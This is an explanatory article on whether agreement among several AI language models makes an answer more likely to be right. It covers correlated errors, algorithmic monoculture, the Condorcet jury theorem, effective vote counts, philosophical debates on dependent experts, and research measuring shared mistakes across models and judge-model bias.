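# Do several AI models agreeing make an answer more likely to be right? Correlated errors and the limits of comparing language models

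## Why do people compare several AI models, and what has to be true for agreement to mean something?

Large language models, the computer programs behind AI assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from an enormous amount of text to continue a passage word by word. Several companies build them, and people increasingly check an answer by putting the same question to more than one. For example, a voter might ask five assistants whether a measure on her ballot would raise a certain tax, and consider the matter settled when all five answer yes.

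She may well be right to. If five people had each read the measure on their own, their agreement would be good evidence, but if all five had relied on the same newspaper column, it would be no better evidence than the column itself. Her five assistants fall somewhere between these cases because language models tend to make correlated errors, which means they get the same questions wrong, or make the same kind of mistake, more often than they would if their errors were independent.

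### Tools that invite the comparison

The voter could ask five models in separate browser tabs, but a growing number of products will do this for her. A side-by-side display is an interface that sends one question to several models and shows their answers together, sometimes with a summary of where they agree. The models it compares form a panel.

Some of these displays leave the comparing to the user. TeamAI's *A Multi-LLM Platform* offers more than 30 models in one workspace and advertises side-by-side comparison, but doesn't explain how much weight to give matching answers. Users of Dartmouth's chat service can send a prompt to several models at once, or to several copies of the same model, according to Dartmouth's *How can I compare the results of two different models?* The French Ministry of Culture hosts a comparison site, compar:IA, under the slogan "Don't trust the answers of a single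 AI". Visitors chat with two unnamed models, vote for the one they prefer and then learn which models they were. The votes record preferences, so if both models make the same mistake, a visitor may vote for the better-written version of it.

Other products report on agreement directly. Model Council, an early-access feature of Microsoft's Copilot, gives one question to a GPT model and a Claude model, keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. Microsoft tells users that they can then choose an output "with higher confidence". A Microsoft employee posting as gauravanand (2026) explained in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* that a separate judge model writes the summary. The post also covered a different feature, Critique, in which one model drafts a report and another reviews it. Critique scored 7.0 points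 higher than the best previously reported system on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. The post gave no accuracy figure for Council, so users can't tell from it how much confidence to place in agreement between the two reports.

OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models through one service, goes further and merges the models' answers. In OpenRouter's *Fusion*, a panel of models with web search answers in parallel. A judge model then sorts the responses into consensus, contradictions, partial coverage, unique insights and blind spots, and the user gets a single final answer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a similar small program called LLM Council. In his description, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM Council*, the models rank one another's work before a "Chairman" model writes the reply.

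People compare several AI models to get what OpenRouter's *fusion beats frontier* calls "multiple different perspectives". *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) starts from the premise that models differ because their training data and algorithms differ, and it draws on decades of research into human advice. When people combine several opinions, the random errors in each tend to cancel out, and opinions from varied sources correct one another's biases. The benefit is largest when the opinions are independent, which is easy to forget when comparing answers side by side. Tom's Guide's *12 AI models were asked what they really think about humans* is a mild example. Testers asked 12 models for their most controversial opinion about people, and 29 of the 35 responses shared a theme. The headline said that almost all the models had agreed on an "uncomfortable truth".

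### Where a model's answer comes from

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they have it predict each next word or fragment of a word in a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, they adjust the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually followed slightly more probable. After a great many adjustments, the model can write fluently and has absorbed much of what its training text contained, including mistakes.

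Next, people or another model compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers tune the model to give answers more like the ones picked. The votes on compar:IA are data of this kind, and the ministry publishes them so that companies and universities can train models on them.

A model that has only been through these stages knows nothing about events after its training data ends. Many assistants therefore add web search, and the French Ministry of Culture names Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT as examples. If the voter's measure reached the ballot recently, her assistants can't have learned about it in pretraining, so the accuracy of their answers will depend heavily on the pages they retrieve. Five assistants might find five different analyses of the measure, or they might all find the same campaign website.

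### Accuracy, agreement and being wrong together

People who see models' answers side by side tend to confuse how accurate each model is with how often two models agree and how often both get the same question wrong. One of these can be high while another is low. The invented example below has ten yes/no questions, with a tick for each right answer and a cross for each wrong one.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
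|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Model B | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Model C | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Model D | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

Each model answers seven of the ten questions correctly. A and B agree on every question and miss the same three, so their shared answer is right 70% of the time, as often as A's alone, and a user who asks A learns nothing by also asking B. C and D agree on only four questions (3, 6, 7 and 10), but they are right on all four because they never miss the same one. If two models with this accuracy erred independently, both would be wrong on about 9% of questions (0.3 × 0.3), compared with 30% for A and B and none for C and D.

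The pair with the higher agreement rate is the less useful one. But a voter who sees only five matching answers to one question can't tell which kind of panel produced them.

A raw agreement rate is also a poor guide because accurate models agree often simply by both being right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly must both be right on at least 80% of them. For this reason, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement when both models are wrong, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both miss. On a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question, two models picking among those options at random would match a third of the time, so a rate well above a third points to a shared tendency.

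Agreement is weaker evidence for the voter's question. "Would the measure raise the tax?" has only one wrong answer, so any two assistants that get it wrong will agree. If she had asked how much the tax would rise, assistants that erred separately would probably have given different figures, and she would have known that at least one was wrong.

Her inference would be sound if the models on her panel were conditionally independent, meaning that once you know the true answer, learning whether one model is right doesn't change the odds that another is. The definition holds the true answer fixed because good models agree largely by getting the same facts right, which isn't a problem. Suppose the measure would leave the tax alone, and the voter learns that one assistant wrongly answered yes. If that makes it more likely that the next assistant also answers yes, conditional independence fails.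 This could happen because both retrieved the same misleading page, or because the measure is worded confusingly enough to mislead almost any reader. Asking several copies of one model is about the surest way to violate conditional independence.

For agreement to mean something, the models must be independent and each must do better than guessing, because independent guesses that happen to agree are no more likely to be right. Adding a judge model to summarise the panel doesn't solve the problem of shared errors, because the judge is a language model that makes errors too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

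### One algorithm, many users

Before chatbots were common, researchers studied a version of this problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many people or institutions rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms that behave alike. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single pathogen can wipe out a region planted with one crop. Researchers usually worried about similar sudden shocks. If every bank scores borrowers with the same software, the banks will all fail together when the economy changes in a way the software can't handle. This implied that sharing an algorithm leads to better decisions in normal times but risks a rare disaster.

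Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do damage in normal times as well. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluators, who make mistakes independently of the other firm's evaluators, or it can buy a more accurate algorithmic ranking. Only one vendor sells these rankings, so if both firms buy, they get the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

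If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires later gets the second name on the list because the first is already taken, and any mistake in the list affects both hires. If the later firm had made its own ranking, its first choice would often still have been available. Under many assumptions about how rankings go wrong, that first choice is better on average than the second choice from the shared list. Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate this with a hiring committee that has two posts to fill. After hiring its top candidate, the committee can take the runner-up, or it can reconvene the next day, rank the remaining candidates from scratch and hire the new top choice. Under the same assumptions, reconvening gives a better second hire on average.

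A short proof shows how sharing an algorithm can backfire. If the algorithm is only as accurate as human evaluators, a firm whose rival uses it would rather use its own evaluators, because it benefits from judging independently. At some level above human accuracy, that firm does equally well with either. But a firm with human evaluators does better when its rival also uses them, since a less accurate rival leaves better candidates available. So at this level both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, using it is each firm's best choice whatever the other does, yet both make worse hires on average than if they had kept their own evaluators.

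The result shows what can happen, and the losses in the paper's worked examples are small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case where total hiring quality fell by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected gain was 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. If the algorithm is far better than the humans, sharing it is better, and under one standard model of ranking errors, Plackett–Luce, a competitor's use of the same list makes no difference. *Price of anarchy* is the economists' term for how much is lost when everyone acts in their own interest, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) places a tight bound on that loss for a hiring market with advice. It concludes that monoculture in such markets "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". Kleinberg and Raghavan caution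 that effects this small could persist for a long time without anyone noticing.

The committee's choice applies to the voter, but the hiring loss doesn't apply directly, because she isn't competing with anyone for the right answer. She consults a second assistant hoping for a fresh judgment, like the committee's ranking the next day, but she may get the first assistant's judgment again.

Her assistants needn't be the same program for that to happen. Kleinberg and Raghavan assumed a single vendor but ended by extending their point to decision-makers who rely on "identical or highly correlated evaluations". Other researchers then proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that separate models built from common parts, such as the same training data, are more likely to produce the same outcomes. Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models to see whether a choice among many models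 is a real choice. They found substantial overlap in errors, including between models from different companies.

They also simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If twenty firms all used one model, they would interview the same quarter, and the other 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If the firms chose independently at random, only about 0.3% would get none (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm instead drew a language model at random from the available set, around 20% got none. That is far more than independent choices would produce, but it overstates how much error the models share. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, and twenty careful recruiters working independently would have rejected them too. The 20% reflects both shared mistakes and shared correct judgments,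 as do the voter's five yeses.

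## How much should agreement raise your confidence?

Suppose for now that the voter's assistants err independently, and that each answers 80% of questions like hers correctly, whether the right answer is yes or no. She has no idea at first whether the measure would raise the tax, so she starts with odds of 1 to 1. The first assistant says yes. It would say yes 80% of the time if the measure raised the tax and 20% of the time if it didn't, so a yes is four times as likely in the first case. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability from new evidence, she multiplies her odds by four, which makes them 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second yes raises the odds to 16 to 1, and a third raises them to 64 to 1, or 98.5%. After five yeses, they are 1,024 to 1.

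Writing the rule in odds shows that her conclusion also depends on how likely she thought a tax rise was beforehand and on how many assistants say no. If she had given it a one in ten chance, she would have started at 1 to 9, and three yeses would have brought her to 64 to 9, about 88%. Each no divides the odds by four, so if she starts at even odds, three yeses and two noes leave her at 4 to 1, the same as a single yes.

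The ratio also depends on whether the assistants make more errors when the answer is yes or when it is no. Assistants that were right 95% of the time when the answer is yes but only 65% of the time when it is no would still average 80% if the two answers were equally common. But a yes from one of them would be only 2.7 times as likely when the answer is yes as when it is no (0.95 divided by 0.35). Three yeses would give odds of 20 to 1, or 95%, instead of 98.5%.

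### The jury theorem

The best-known result about agreeing sources is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that takes a majority vote between two alternatives, exactly one of which is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, set out its two assumptions. Voters must be conditionally independent, and each must have the same better-than-even chance of being right. If both hold, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows without limit. (The theorem uses odd-sized groups to avoid ties.)

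If voters are independent and each is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2% and a majority of nine 98.0%. Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time would reach the correct majority decision with a probability of about 0.99999999987. This would make any modern democracy practically infallible on yes/no questions of fact, which they take as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions. They blame the assumption of independence. Assuming equal competence isn't the problem, because other theorists have proved that large groups still approach certainty when some voters are better than others.

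The jury theorem also doesn't quite fit the voter's situation, because it gives the chance that a majority will be right before anyone has seen the votes, and she has already seen them. Three independent assistants with 80% accuracy all agree on 52% of questions, and when they do, they are right 98.5% of the time. On the other 48% they split two to one, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. The theorem's 89.6% is the weighted average of these two rates. So if the assistants are independent, a unanimous answer is more likely to be right than the theorem's figure for the same panel indicates.

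Language-model agents aren't independent of one another. Besides their training data, they often share biases from tuning and cues in the prompt, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*.

### How many votes is a correlated panel worth?

One way to measure how much information is lost to correlation is to calculate how many independent models would provide as much information as the correlated panel. Each model scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. If a model is right with probability p, the variance of its score (a measure of how much it scatters around its average) is σ² = p(1 − p). The panel's result is the average of n such scores, and it is more informative when its variance is smaller.

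For independent models the variance of the average is σ²/n. If every pair of models has an error correlation of ρ, each pair adds shared scatter that doesn't cancel out. The variance of the total is then nσ² for the models themselves plus n(n − 1)ρσ² for the pairs, counting each pair in both directions. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

A panel of m independent models would have a variance of σ²/m. The two match when

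m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and this m is the effective number of votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, take the formula from Leslie Kish's work of 1965, where it served to correct survey samples whose respondents resemble one another. When ρ is zero, m equals n, and when ρ is 1, m is 1 however many models there are. In between, m rises with n but never passes 1/ρ.

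Researchers have measured a ρ of about 0.39 on a real panel of nine models. At ρ = 0.39, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.39 = 4.12, so the nine models are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models at the same ρ cannot raise the number of independent votes above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Most of the gain comes from the first few models. Three are worth 1.7 votes, five are worth 2.0, and a hundred would be worth 2.5.

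Copies of one model do worse. With ρ at about 0.9, which Fortuna and Bertalanič use as an illustration, the ceiling is 1.1 votes. They also tested teams of up to 30 copies of the same model, for each of 13 openly available models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy answered 34.3% correctly when it had to give its answer before any explanation. With 30 copies, at least one had the right answer on 54.4% of the problems, but voting achieved almost none of that possible gain. As copies are added, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, which is wrong on many problems.

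Putting the effective number of votes into Bayes' rule does not reliably show how likely a unanimous answer is to be right. For the nine models, it would give odds of 4 to the power 2.2, or about 21 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. But the formula for the effective number was derived from the scatter of an average, and the voter needs to know how often nine matching answers are all wrong. Two panels can have the same accuracy, ρ and effective number of votes and still differ a great deal in how often that happens.

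### Why the average correlation isn't enough

Suppose that every model is 80% accurate, that ρ = 0.4 and that the voter again starts from even odds. Two models are then both right on 70.4% of questions and both wrong on 10.4%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. When they agree, they are therefore right 87% of the time, whatever the reason for the correlation.

But a correlation describes pairs of models, so it doesn't determine how often three or nine models are wrong together. Two invented cases show how much that rate can vary when the correlation stays the same.

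In the first, every model repeats one shared answer on 40% of questions, and that answer is right 80% of the time. On the rest, the models answer independently with the same accuracy. This produces a ρ of exactly 0.4. Three models are then all correct with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8³ = 0.627, and all wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2³ = 0.085. So when three agree, they are right 88% of the time. The same calculation gives 87% for five models and 83% for nine.

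In the second case, the models don't copy each other, but some questions are harder than others. Each question has its own success rate, and every model answers it correctly with that probability, independently of the others. The models' errors still cluster because many models get the same hard questions wrong. Statisticians often let the success rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and call the result a beta-binomial model. A beta distribution with parameters 1.2 and 0.3 has an average of 0.8 and gives a ρ of 0.4. The first yes then multiplies the voter's odds by 1.2/0.3, the second by 2.2/1.3, the third by 3.2/2.3, and so on. Three yeses bring her odds to 9.4 to 1, and nine bring them to 24 to 1.

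| Matching answers | Independent models | Copying, ρ = 0.4 | Varying difficulty, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 93.5% |
| 9 | over 99.99% | 83.4% | 96.0% |

When models may be copying, unanimous agreement among more of them should lower the voter's confidence, because large groups of independent models rarely all agree. Nine independent models with 80% accuracy all agree on only about 13% of questions, while copying models agree every time they copy. The chance that the models were copying is 56% when three agree and 83% when nine agree. As the panel grows, unanimity is stronger evidence that she is seeing one answer repeated, so her confidence falls back towards the 80% that one answer deserves.

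When difficulty varies smoothly, a ninth model agreeing still raises your confidence a little. If the models don't copy, all nine are wrong only on questions that nearly every model gets wrong, and this difficulty curve includes few of those. All nine are wrong on about 2% of questions, compared with 8% when they copy.

A single dissenting answer should raise the voter's confidence in one kind of panel and lower it in the other, even though the two have the same accuracy and correlation. Suppose eight of the nine assistants answer yes and one answers no. If the panel is the copying kind, the no means that it wasn't copying this time, so the eight yeses count in full and her confidence rises from 83% to 99.99%. If difficulty varies, the no suggests a harder question, and her confidence falls from 96% to about 84%.

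Unanimity is stronger evidence when difficulty varies, but majority votes are more accurate in the copying case. A majority of nine is right on about 91% of questions with copying and 84% when difficulty varies. Real panels presumably mix the two, since assistants that retrieve the same web page are close to copying, while a confusingly worded measure is hard for all of them. Neither column of the table therefore gives the value of five yeses from real assistants, and the voter can't tell from a published figure for ρ which column is closer.

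Krishna Ladha, a political scientist, wrote the early systematic work on voters like these. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, in articles published from 1992 to 1995 Ladha showed that shared information and other common causes typically produce correlated votes even when jurors don't influence one another, and proved versions of the jury theorem with a much weaker independence assumption. His 1993 version uses a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti and covers interchangeable voters, meaning that it doesn't matter which of them cast which vote. Roughly, a long run of interchangeable votes behaves as if someone first drew a success rate at random and each voter then independently had that chance of being right.

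Both invented cases fit this description. In the copying case, the success rate is 1 on 32% of questions, 0 on 8% and 0.8 on the remaining 60%. Those rates have the same average and variance as the smooth curve. For a panel of this kind, ρ is the variance of the success rates divided by p(1 − p), a relation that Fortuna and Bertalanič credit to Ladha and to Philip Boland. Unanimity depends on how many questions have a success rate close to zero, which the variance doesn't capture.

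### When does one more believer count?

Philosophers have argued over the same problem with human experts, asking whether a layperson who hears two experts disagree should side with the one whom more experts support. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, doubted that the numbers alone should decide it. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but hearing from a follower adds nothing once you have heard from the guru. Similarly, a rumour is no more credible the fourth time you hear it if all four people picked it up uncritically from the same place.

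Goldman made the argument precise with Bayes' rule. Call the experts X and Y and the claim H. X's belief in H multiplies the odds by the chance that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the chance that X would believe it if it were false. Y's belief then multiplies them again by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Goldman noticed that the ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as Y does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. He called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second believer adds weight only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. This requires only partial conditional independence, so experts can have a lot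 in common and still be worth consulting separately.

On the copying panel, once the first assistant has answered yes, the second agrees 88% of the time if yes is true and 52% of the time if it is false. The second yes therefore multiplies the odds by 1.7, where an independent one would multiply them by 4. The third yes multiplies them by only 1.09. The fourth fails Goldman's condition and lowers the odds slightly, because it is more likely when the first three are wrong than when they are right. If three assistants are wrong together, they are almost certainly copying, so the fourth agrees with them 95% of the time. If they are right, they may well be answering independently, and the fourth agrees with them only 90% of the time.

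Goldman concluded that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one. If nine copying assistants answer yes, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of yes. If two other assistants with the same 80% accuracy, independent of the nine and of each other, answer no, their answers together favour no by 16 to 1. The voter should then be about 76% confident that no is right.

To judge whether the condition holds, a layperson would need to know how Y reached its belief. Goldman described two ways that would justify extra trust. Y might reach the belief without relying on X, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. Or Y might start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered and find that they fail. The voter would have the first kind of support if one assistant worked from the text of the measure and another from an independent budget analysis. An assistant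 that reviews another's draft, as in Microsoft's Critique feature, would provide the second kind if it would have caught a mistake.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman a more generous starting point, which is to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that experts' opinions are independent apart from any agreement the truth explains, and to count how many experts hold each view. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often absorb the views of some third person or group, even when they never influence each other directly, and that laypeople can know this. His answer applies at least as well to AI assistants trained on much of the same text.

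### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agreed with Goldman that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but argued that dependent opinions can add evidence. He held that Goldman's formal argument needs an "illegitimate assumption". Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the dispute, explain the objection with an example about weather forecasts. Suppose several sensible people repeat whatever a certain meteorologist predicts. They know nothing about meteorology, but they may be good judges of meteorologists, and their reliance on this one is evidence that she is good. On this view, Goldman treated the layperson's estimate of the expert as fixed when the followers' trust should raise it.

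An invented example shows that Coady has a point, and how far it goes. Suppose the meteorologist is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a bad one, who is right half the time. Her forecast is then 70% likely to be correct. A neighbour repeats 80% of what good forecasters predict and 40% of what bad ones predict. If he repeats her forecast, it becomes about 77% likely to be correct. More neighbours who judged her separately and repeated the forecast would raise the figure further, but never above 90%, because they can only establish that she is a good forecaster.

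This may not refute Goldman's condition. From the layperson's point of view, the neighbour meets it, because true forecasts come more often from good forecasters and so the neighbour is more likely to repeat a true forecast than a false one. Coady's example does defeat the simpler principle that someone who adopts another person's opinion wholesale can never add support for it. If the voter's five assistants all rely on the official analysis of the measure because they assessed several pages and judged it the most trustworthy, their choice is evidence in its favour, but not if they rely on it because it was the first search result. In both cases, their agreement can't justify more confidence than the analysis itself deserves, unless they also checked it.

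Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013 to a principle that several philosophers regarded as obvious, that a totally dependent opinion gives no additional support. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) sets out her argument with a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the other, but Chad copied from Beth. On Lackey's view, Chad's answer carries some weight if he checked Beth's work, or at least satisfied himself that she was reliable, because he then relied on her autonomously. If he copied without thinking, his answer carries no weight, but Lackey explains that by his irrationality. She restricts the principle to people who reason equally well, so it doesn't apply to Chad in that case.

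Barnett replies that this last step depends on what makes people equals. Chad, who copies Beth blindly, is a worse reasoner than she is but exactly as accurate. If accuracy is what matters, he is her equal, and only a principle about dependence can explain why his answer adds no evidence to hers. Accuracy seems the better measure for the voter, since she wants the right answer about the tax. Two assistants can score equally on a test of factual questions and still depend on each other completely.

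In Barnett's stronger case, nobody copies anyone. Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from its head movements, and millions of other people use a different method that relies on how the chicken struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, nobody ever misapplies them, and everyone is equally rational. Dawn judges that a passing chicken is female, and the millions judge that it is male. An onlooker who knows all this should be about evenly split, because one method has failed on this chicken and nothing indicates which. The millions count as one person because anyone who knew one of their verdicts could have predicted the rest. On Barnett's account of dependence, when agreement can be foreseen with certainty, the shared belief is worth only as much as one of the beliefs would be alone.

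The voter's position is closer to the chicken case than to the guru case. Her assistants probably don't consult each other, and each may process her question competently, but they may all be using what amounts to the same method. The useful test then, as in Goldman's condition, is whether she could have predicted the fifth yes from the first just as confidently if the first had been wrong. Predictability alone doesn't show that agreement is worthless, because she could also predict that five very accurate assistants would agree on an easy question.

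### Common causes

Dietrich and Spiekermann explain how such dependence arises among people who never communicate. In their example, a government asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and keeps them apart. Most reasonable economists will be wrong if the public data make the banks look healthier than they are, or if the economists all interpret the data with the same faulty theory. The weather could also affect all their judgments by giving them headaches. Each of these is a common cause, something that influences several opinions at once, and separating the economists doesn't remove it.

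*Independent Opinions?* (2013), by the same two authors, distinguishes several meanings of "independent". Condorcet's theorem needs conditional independence, which allows opinions to have one common cause, the truth itself, but a second common cause violates it. If sunny weather makes jurors lenient, one juror's mistaken acquittal makes another's more likely. Opinions become independent if you hold every common cause fixed and the people don't influence one another.

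That last kind of independence is the easiest to defend, but it justifies less confidence than Condorcet's. Suppose the wording of the ballot measure is so misleading that each assistant has only a 30% chance of reading it correctly. The assistants may still be independent given that wording, in which case a majority of three is right 22% of the time and a majority of nine 10% of the time. The jury theorem's usual result is reversed, because adding assistants makes the majority less likely to be right. The voter, who doesn't know that the wording is misleading, sees only that more assistants agree.

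Larger groups can still do better on average across easy and misleading questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a revised jury theorem from assumptions that allow for common causes, and conclude that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The varying-difficulty case shows the same pattern. One model is right on 80% of questions, a majority of three on 82% and a majority of nine on 84%. No panel exceeds 85%, because most models are more likely to be wrong than right on the remaining 15% of questions.

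Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that because large crowds can be wrong, what voters know and share matters in a democracy. If numbers alone made a crowd infallible, deliberation and education would hardly matter, and deliberation might even do harm by making voters less independent. The same holds for the panel of assistants. If all five have read a misleading campaign page, adding a sixth that reads the same page will bring the voter no closer to the truth, but giving the five the text of the measure might.

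## How often do language models make the same mistake?

Researchers measure shared mistakes by giving many models the same test and comparing what each one got wrong. Much of the data already exists, because organisations that rank models often publish every answer the models gave. The method only works for questions with known answers, so it can't show whether models leave the same points out of an open-ended reply. None of the tests covers ballot measures, so they give the voter only a rough idea of how many separate opinions her five yeses represent.

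### Picking the same wrong option

Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, had the answers of 71 models to 14,042. Both take their questions from versions of MMLU, an exam that spans many academic subjects. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong.

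When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched 33% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so random picks would have matched about 13% of the time, but the models matched 42% of the time. Every pair of models on Hugging Face matched more often than chance, and so did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

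Some pairs of models were close to duplicates. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, as one would expect if Meta built one from the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Anyone who put both on a panel would in effect have asked one model twice, and could not have told this from the names.

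To find out which models overlap most, the researchers ran a regression, a calculation that estimates how much each feature of a pair matters while holding the others fixed. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement when both are wrong, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. (Many Helm models are proprietary, so the researchers couldn't compare their architectures.)

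When two models were both wrong, they were also more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall, whoever made them. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more often on Helm. On Helm, the wrong answers of two strong models from different companies would therefore usually match more often than those of two average models from the same company. The features in the regression accounted for 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm, so much of the variation comes from factors the researchers didn't record.

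### Allowing for how accurate the models are

The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong doesn't measure how often both are wrong. If there is only one question that both models get wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to it, they score 100%, even though comparing their answers would expose every other mistake either one makes.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that does include it, called error consistency. It starts from the observed overlap, the share of questions on which two models are either both right or both wrong. Two unrelated models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would overlap by chance on this share of the questions:

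expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the overlap beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The four models in the earlier ten-question table are all 70% accurate, so the expected overlap for any pair is 0.58. A and B overlap on every question, which gives a κ of 1. C and D overlap on four of the ten, which gives a κ of −0.43, so they overlap less than unrelated models would. When two models are equally accurate, κ equals their error correlation. When their accuracies differ, κ is closer to zero than the error correlation is.

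Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with sixteen image-recognition programs of different designs. In all three experiments with altered pictures, the programs' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. In two of the three, consistency between programs and people was close to zero. Accuracy scores alone would not have revealed that the programs shared a pattern of mistakes that people didn't.

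Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model gives. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore devised a version called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. In its simplest form, the observed agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. If every question has k options, unrelated models would agree by chance on

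chance = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

The division by k − 1 is there because two models that both miss a question still have to choose the same wrong option. The rest of the formula is as before:

CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose two models each answer eight of ten four-option questions correctly. Both are right on seven, each gets one right that the other misses, and both miss the last one. Their error consistency is 0.38 whichever wrong answers they gave on the last question. The chance agreement for CAPA is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they gave the same wrong answer, they agree on eight questions and CAPA is 0.42. If they gave different wrong answers, they agree on seven and CAPA is 0.13.

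The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option instead of its single chosen answer. The observed agreement is then

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options o. This is the chance that two answers drawn from the models' probabilities would match. The average probability that a model gives the correct option takes the place of its accuracy. The change matters on close calls. If one assistant put 51% on yes and another put 49%, the voter would see opposite answers from two models that hardly differ. Their chosen answers don't agree at all on that question, but their probabilities give an observed agreement of about 0.5.

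Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They calculated CAPA for 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options) and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (a reasoning test). They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests, in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most of the reasoning tasks. Error consistency also rose, but a measure that compares whole probability distributions showed no clear trend.

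The overlap was far from total. Falcon3 and Llama 3.1, two small models tuned to follow instructions, had a CAPA of 0.17. Even identical models would score below 1 unless they were certain of every answer, because two answers sampled from an unsure model can differ.

Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models share more errors, but both teams relied on the Hugging Face leaderboard, so their results aren't independent. The HELM data adds more support because it comes from a separate leaderboard with many proprietary models.

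### When one model marks another

Shared mistakes also distort the scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues measured this by using the most accurate model from each company as a judge and replacing the answer key with the judge's answers. On Helm, every judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and to understate the accuracy of stronger ones.

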